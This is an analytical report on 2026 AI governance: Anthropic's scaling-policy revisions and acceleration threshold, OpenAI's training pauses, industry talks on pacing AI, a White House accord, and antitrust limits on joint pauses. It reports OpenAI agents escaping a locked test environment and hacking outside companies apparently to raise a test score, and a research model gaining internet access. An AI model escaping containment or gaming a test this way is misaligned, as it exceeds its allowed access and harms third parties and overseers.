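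The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to publishing risk reports on its models every three to six months, and it sets public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change. He argued that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped, which made some of the original hopes for these policies look untenable. But he thought testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match had changed companies' behaviour and shaped legislation, while calls for an immediate pause had achieved much less. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point the original policy implied, because researchers could not have learned from the models that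 came in between. Some critics reply that the people who spent those years on company policies should have argued for direct regulation, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

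Anthropic deserves credit for announcing and explaining the change before reaching the higher levels, when it could have kept the promise on paper and found a way around it later. But this makes little difference for coordination. A rival that had planned its own restraint around the 2023 promise could have relied on it for only about two and a half years, and the promise would have been gone before it became hard to keep.

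### A threshold met by forecast

The most relevant threshold for a short AI emergency concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, this threshold is met if the company assesses that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

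Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold advance. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold advance.

This is a demanding condition, and researchers would feel the effect of AI long before it was met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates how much faster they would have to work to meet it. Some progress comes from added computing power, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace,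 so she puts the speed-up needed by now at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. A trigger based on researchers' productivity would have gone off earlier, but it would have relied on informal reports like this one.

Several assessments of the same threshold appeared between August and November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the wording of Anthropic's successive stock-market filings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the unpublished version of the company's August risk report.

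| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| August | Unpublished version of the report | Best estimate just under two, but plausibly above it |
| 2 November | First amended filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it already |
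| 6 November | Cotra's essay | It looks as if Anthropic has crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The people involved disagreed less than the table suggests. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. At that pace, a year yields about 11 days less progress than two normal years. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

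No available measurement could have settled whether a threshold had been crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around METR's estimate of a doubling as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a company could honestly report for many months either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not.

The outside review was also slow. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR with data over about 11 weeks. That is as long as the World Bank's pandemic insurance took, and more than two fifths of a six-month window. METR also could not overrule the company, because the policy leaves the final assessment to Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February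 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

It is sensible to let the company act on what it expects, because by the time a faster trend appears in the data, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast that the company keeps secret, and Anthropic didn't disclose in its filing of 10 November which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

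Anthropic had also reworded the threshold while approaching it, in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date to which METR's doubts apply. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has been hard to define. Mowshowitz is less charitable in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicting that if a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the line or find another way to ignore it.

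The November announcement is some evidence against that prediction, since Anthropic could have defended the opposite conclusion. The announcement's placement in a document for investors may matter, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Two days later, Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The announcement also required little of Anthropic, because meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to stop anything.

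### What Anthropic now has to do

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will also test its models' tendencies systematically and publish reports on all this work, subject to outside review. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had already met one target almost three months early, completing an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters on 6 October. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

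Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet it if other developers don't. Under that standard, a developer at this stage should be able to argue strongly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, and that neither thieves backed by leading states nor its own employees with the most access could use the models to cause one.

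Anthropic's earlier promise would have required more of it here. Since March 2025, the old policy had included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with its own required safeguards. If Anthropic had made the same announcement under that version, it would have had to pause unless those safeguards were in place. It withdrew the promise eight and a half months before the announcement.

A narrower promise to delay survives in an appendix, where it depends on what competitors do:

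| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay development? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their level of safety | Yes, until it does |
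| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover the case that most worries people who study AI races, in which a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations outside the table, but does not promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a given situation applies. The leader in the invented case could hardly have clear evidence that neither rival would soon catch up.

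OpenAI's framework of April 2025 contains a similar clause, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than a simple exemption, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to competitors, they could all weaken their standards together without any of them breaking its policy.

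### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

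Both pauses look like ad hoc decisions, because they followed incidents, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework concerned capabilities, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote much of the procedure after it had acted. Following the second pause, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and set up a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

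A company can evidently stop alone, without a trigger or an agreement with its rivals. But the second pause lasted only 11 days and OpenAI could end it whenever it was satisfied, so it gave up little of its position. OpenAI also had a strong interest in regaining control of its systems. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the company would stop for several months over a danger its own engineers disputed.

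### Misfit, weak enforcement or promises made alone

One explanation for this record is that companies wrote thresholds in 2023 and 2024 for models they had not yet seen, and many of those thresholds proved poorly suited to the models that followed. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them. It revised its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026. It also found that detailed lists of required safeguards were too rigid.

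The poor fit of the triggers explains the disputes over them, but it does not explain why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its thresholds and testing methods but kept its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. It could have done the same in February 2026.

Weak enforcement made the withdrawal possible. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, and need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Zhang and colleagues report that California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The law also lets a developer replace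 its framework if it publishes the new one and its reasons for the change.

However, Anthropic installed its biological safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI paused in 2026, without being forced to. Companies have kept their promises, and gone beyond them, when the burden was moderate. Enforcement would matter most for the more burdensome promises.

The third explanation, that each promise bound only one company, best fits what changed in February. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added reports and outside reviews, all of which it can maintain regardless of what its rivals do. It gave up the general promise to pause, whose value depends heavily on whether others pause too, and kept a version for cases where pausing would not let a less careful rival overtake it. Its filings show the same pattern. Mowshowitz interprets them to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own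 but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

This explanation deserves some suspicion because it suits Anthropic best, and a company that simply wanted to keep training would give the same one. Anthropic has promised to match its close competitors or delay if all of them make a strong, checkable case that their own models are safe. Its response in that situation could show whether the explanation is sincere, but it has not yet had to choose.

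## Bargaining over the pace of AI, June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the leading AI developers tried to agree on restraint together. Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow frontier development jointly, but the bargaining began in earnest after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into outside companies. The table counts the days from that disclosure:

| Date | Days | What happened or is due |
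|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2026 | 7 | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace development |
| 12 September | 53 | The leaders of four developers endorsed slower development |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies signed an accord on safety controls with President Trump |
| 3 December | 135 | The six set their first deadlines |
| 31 December | 163 | They are due to have hired outside auditors |
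| 31 January 2027 | 194 | They are due to have minimum internal standards |

The four leaders endorsed a slowdown within nine hours, but twelve weeks later no public agreement limited how fast any of their companies could develop AI.

### An incident and a petition

OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. That delay is a bad sign for any agreement that relies on developers to report their own emergencies.

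A week after the disclosure, the employees published their joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted US support for international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording.

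Some signatories disagreed about what they were asking for. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes from comments they posted with their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

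Sawyer gives the simplest case for preparing early, one that even a sceptic about pacing could accept. But all three could support the statement because it left open what the tools would do and who would design them. The seven days also slightly overstate how quickly the statement came together. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it and had presumably started before OpenAI's disclosure.

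### Nine hours on a Saturday

Little of this became company policy over the next six weeks. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and some legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

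Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, but added that "the details need working through". The times of the replies come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

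Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis announced no similar commitment, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) point out in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Although the subject was the pace of AI, the commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI were about inspection.

An endorsement on social media can be this quick because nobody has to negotiate it. Each man could post without asking a board, a regulator or a rival, and none of them gave up anything his competitors could gain. Refusing might have been harder that weekend, because the public was alarmed and legislators were looking for ways to act. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

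### How much slowing the plan allows

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

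He wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough that they can make each one safe and have outsiders confirm it. Like Karnofsky, he thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Researchers can learn much more about the dangers from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

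1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law may stand in the way.
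3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

The US lead over China limits the second step. Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than US companies' lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. If that lead is about seven months, as Finke estimates, American companies acting without China could gain only about seven of the 12 to 24 months Amodei hopes for, and they could use those months only once. The remaining 5 to 17 months would have to come from an agreement with China or a longer lead.

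If American companies are currently moving faster than Chinese ones, they could slow to the Chinese pace and keep their whole seven-month lead. If they slowed to half the Chinese pace, the lead would last 14 months. This may be why Amodei describes the trade as going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", which he thinks gives up relatively little strategic advantage. But American companies would have to estimate how fast their Chinese competitors are moving, and an error of a few months would amount to most of the lead.

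ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would give the most time, but he considers it the hardest to agree on and the least likely.

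David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, replied that night. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge was weaker against the essay, which argued for coordination across the whole industry, than it would have been against a company that wanted rules only for its rivals. Altman partly accepted it. He said OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an exemption from competition law to start addressing safety. By the end of the month the company had paused some training and announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but these decisions applied only to its own models.

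### Talks among companies, resistance in Washington

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were also privately discussing an industry safety body, according to a report by The Information relayed in International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). The body could set common standards and perhaps checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models became more powerful. It would have been the first arrangement in this episode that could include a trigger and an adjudicator. However, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other industry leaders disliked the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety by themselves. Within a week of the essay, four subscribers to AI services also sued the companies, accusing them of coordinating a slowdown.

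Trump did not want one. That month he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. On 19 September he announced plans to create an "AI Force" and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth.

By 16 September, Congress had almost lost its chance to act before the elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. About the same time, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried and failed to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

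So when the executives went to the White House on 29 September, they were negotiating with a president who opposed regulation, and Congress was unlikely to impose anything stricter if they failed to agree. In the bargaining models described earlier, a party settles for less when its alternative gets worse. Amodei wanted binding limits and had no other route to them that autumn, while companies that preferred to avoid such limits could accept almost any voluntary agreement.

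### The accord of 29 September

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. (xAI is the former name of Musk's SpaceXAI, and "super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

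1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same.
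4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirement and set no penalty. It contained little beyond some verification, one of the six parts of a complete commitment. It had no condition that would make anyone slow down, so a company could set up all four layers and then double its speed without violating the accord.

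The auditors also differ from the evaluators in Amodei's plan, who would have offices and access badges and could watch training as it happened. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor to assess whether its controls work. Alaga and Schuett preferred a single auditor for all developers. An auditor who knows one company well can still tell its board about a dangerous model, but cannot tell the other five companies to stop.

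Reactions followed the signatories' earlier positions. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Both could be sincere, since the accord gave people who wanted companies to police themselves most of what they sought but did very little for those who wanted a limit on speed.

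The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. It was one of two attempts that month to rush through binding safeguards. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, which was enough to block the request but doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Bipartisan talks on another bill had also stalled. The Speaker of the House, who was at the White House with the executives, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November.

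California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September, almost three weeks before six companies promised to use AI auditors. The laws set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, but they do not govern how fast anyone may develop AI.

### Sixty-five days to set a date

The accord had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a task force to follow up on it, now called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In a six-month window, 120 days would be about two thirds of the time.

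On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

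The six companies gave themselves 93 days from the signing to hire auditors, which is slow for a step they had already agreed to in September. Like the payments that rescued Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, hiring an auditor is something a company can do on its own authority, without a treaty or a rival's consent. But the bankers faced a collapse within days if they failed, whereas an AI company that had not chosen an auditor by October would face no particular consequence.

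The dates look even later given Amodei's own forecast that a swarm of agents could threaten the internet 6 to 12 months after his essay. On that forecast, the danger might begin in March 2027, about six weeks after the first board committees are supposed to meet.

In November Amodei returned to the subject the accord had left out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) extend what companies have already promised in some form. The other two are speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its successors by itself) and pacing frontier AI development in general. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first voluntary steps towards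 the other principles.

Suppose a speed limit required a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help build the next one. For a company that produces a new model every four months, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle to six months at most, and to less if staff could do other work with the old model in the meantime. The rule would have to define "new model", because companies update their models continually, and "help", because their engineers use AI for most of their code. Someone inside the company would also have to check compliance. Embedded evaluators could probably do that, which is a good reason to install them before the rule takes effect.

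But a wait that binds only Anthropic would set it back two or three months relative to its competitors with every model. For all of them to accept the wait, they would have to agree on those definitions. Four leaders endorsed the idea of pacing the frontier on 12 September without having to define anything. On 2 December, 81 days later, Mowshowitz (2026) still opened *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* by asking what it means to pace the frontier and which concrete steps that requires.

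### What governments agreed to

Other governments also found it easier to agree on general aims than on limits. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that could compel most frontier developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

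Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year would be quick compared with WHO's pandemic talks, but it would end in November 2027, two months after the end of Amodei's 6-to-12-month range.

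The United States and China have got as far as a channel for discussing accidents. In September, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline is a small standing procedure that would be useful if an escaped AI system crossed borders, but like the Moscow–Washington hotline, it does not oblige either side to limit anything.

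An agreement on pace with China looks much further away. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the kind of moment of doubt that the American executives were. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls protect the American lead, and the size of that lead limits how far American companies can slow down. But China has an equally good reason to see an offer of joint restraint as another way to preserve that lead, since the offer would come from a rival that is also trying to keep China behind.

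### A narrower agreement on cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could coordinate on a specific issue. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. They are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms, and have restricted access to the findings. Both also now plan to switch to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

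Each of these terms is concrete enough that somebody could eventually notice a breach. Agreement was easier because only two companies were involved, and each had discovered the problem itself and needed no auditor to convince it. Their interests were also similar, since neither could expect to sell more by publishing an attack on the internet and both would suffer if someone else did. In terms of the two-country model, the gain from breaking the agreement was small, so they could trust each other more easily than they could over a training run worth billions of dollars.

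Here too, the agreement did not cover pace. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies agreed on what to do with the knowledge they already had, but their joint statement did not announce a pause.

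### Was the bargaining working?

On a hopeful reading, the parties moved a long way between July and December. In July the employees had asked for tools that did not exist. By December six fierce competitors, including Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, had accepted outside auditors, and at least one company had evaluators working inside it. The president signed a safety text within a month of calling the warnings a hoax. If a slowdown depends on checking that rivals are slowing, inspection has to come first, and Amodei calls it the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The accord came 17 days after his essay, which is fast by most standards, though not for the emergency he describes.

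The less charitable reading is that everyone settled for what they would have accepted anyway. As the texts became more specific, their subject changed from the speed of AI development to how it would be audited. Fearon's explanation of vague agreements fits well, because people at the White House had other reasons to sign. The elections were five weeks away and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Before the accord, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

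So far, the evidence on pace favors the second reading. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic had sped up, and the company released another model in November. Some of that speed came from work done before the essay, so it does not prove bad faith, but nobody outside the company can yet point to a slowdown. The first reading is stronger on outside inspection, because a company that lets evaluators into its offices has given up some real control over what the world learns about it.

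It is less clear how much can be learned from this case about a real emergency. Nobody had declared one. The July attack did little damage, several of the parties did not believe in the danger, and the president was opposed, so the companies could put off the hard terms without immediate consequences. Real alarm might make them agree faster or bargain harder. The number of days to the accord also depends on the starting point, and is 117 if counted from Anthropic's June statement. The private talks are known only through leaks, so the companies may have settled more among themselves than they have announced, or may have tried and failed.

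The standards due on 31 January will be a better test than the accord was. Each company must state the minimum controls it will apply to its own models. If several companies include a limit on how soon a new model may work on its successor, the auditors will have a commitment on pace to check.

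## Legal permission and verification: what takes longer than the window

If several companies write the same limit on pace into their January standards, their lawyers will want to know whether the companies agreed on it. In the United States, an agreement among rivals to develop products more slowly may be illegal even if it makes everyone safer. A lawful agreement would also be of little use if the parties could not check on each other. Even if they bargain quickly, they may have to wait for legal permission and for inspectors.

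### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how Section 1 might apply to AI.

A plaintiff first has to show that there was an agreement. A company that stops training on its own has not made one, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

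If a court finds that competitors made an agreement, it usually applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning the court will not consider any justification for them. Agreements to restrict output are a standard example, and a pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

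Even under the rule of reason, the companies might lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI developers more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

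A company that loses in court pays three times the damage. Suppose a court found that a three-month pause had made AI services 10 percent less valuable to 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The damage would be $300 million and the award $900 million, and business customers might claim much more. A company that expected a catastrophe would presumably accept that risk, but one that was only fairly worried might follow its lawyers' advice not to pause.

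Felstead uses Alaga and Schuett's versions of coordinated pausing to show that stronger commitments carry more legal risk. Voluntary pausing is fairly safe because each developer decides for itself, whereas a court could treat a formal agreement as a plain restriction on output. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are easier to defend. However, one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market, so a court might treat the contracts as an agreement among the developers.

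A pause holds because the parties have committed to it, must notify each other, can inspect each other and will punish cheating. A plaintiff would use these features to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep joint promises vague, in addition to the reasons from bargaining theory.

Vague promises may not keep companies out of court either. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the endorsements of 12 September and the employees' statement in July. They accept that a company may slow down by itself. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) adds that they don't object to companies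 asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Public posts endorsing an essay seem weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to be careful about the next meeting.

### How long permission takes

Companies can ask the government for antitrust guidance in advance. The Justice Department reviews specific proposals, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that both procedures often take months.

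They can be much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic health and safety within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and on 4 April the Justice Department cleared a joint effort by medical suppliers. A request by AI companies to deliver less would probably take longer, because the medical suppliers were working with the government to deliver more.

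General guidance has been slower. The agencies had guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them as outdated. The agencies announced an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance. Comments were due by 21 May, according to Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches*. In November, antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance on AI safety.

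Guidance would also protect companies only from the agencies that issued it, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. When the same fear discouraged companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, the agencies issued a reassuring statement in April 2014, and Congress followed 20 months later with a law in December 2015.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would extend that approach to AI. It would protect companies that coordinate delays in developing or releasing models in order to address listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. A leading developer could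 find it hard to prove that this was its only purpose, because a pause that protects the public may also protect its lead. The Just Security article was written by people who advised the bill's sponsors and support the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on an attempt to pass an exemption as part of a larger law.

Felstead considers the cleanest remedy to be a legal duty to stop. If Congress required developers to halt when a model crossed a stated threshold, developers that halted would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. But Congress would have to agree on the threshold, which companies and experts have found hardest. Changing the law on joint research would be a smaller step. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act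 guarantees that courts will judge research ventures under the rule of reason, but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add an exception to that exclusion for temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger.

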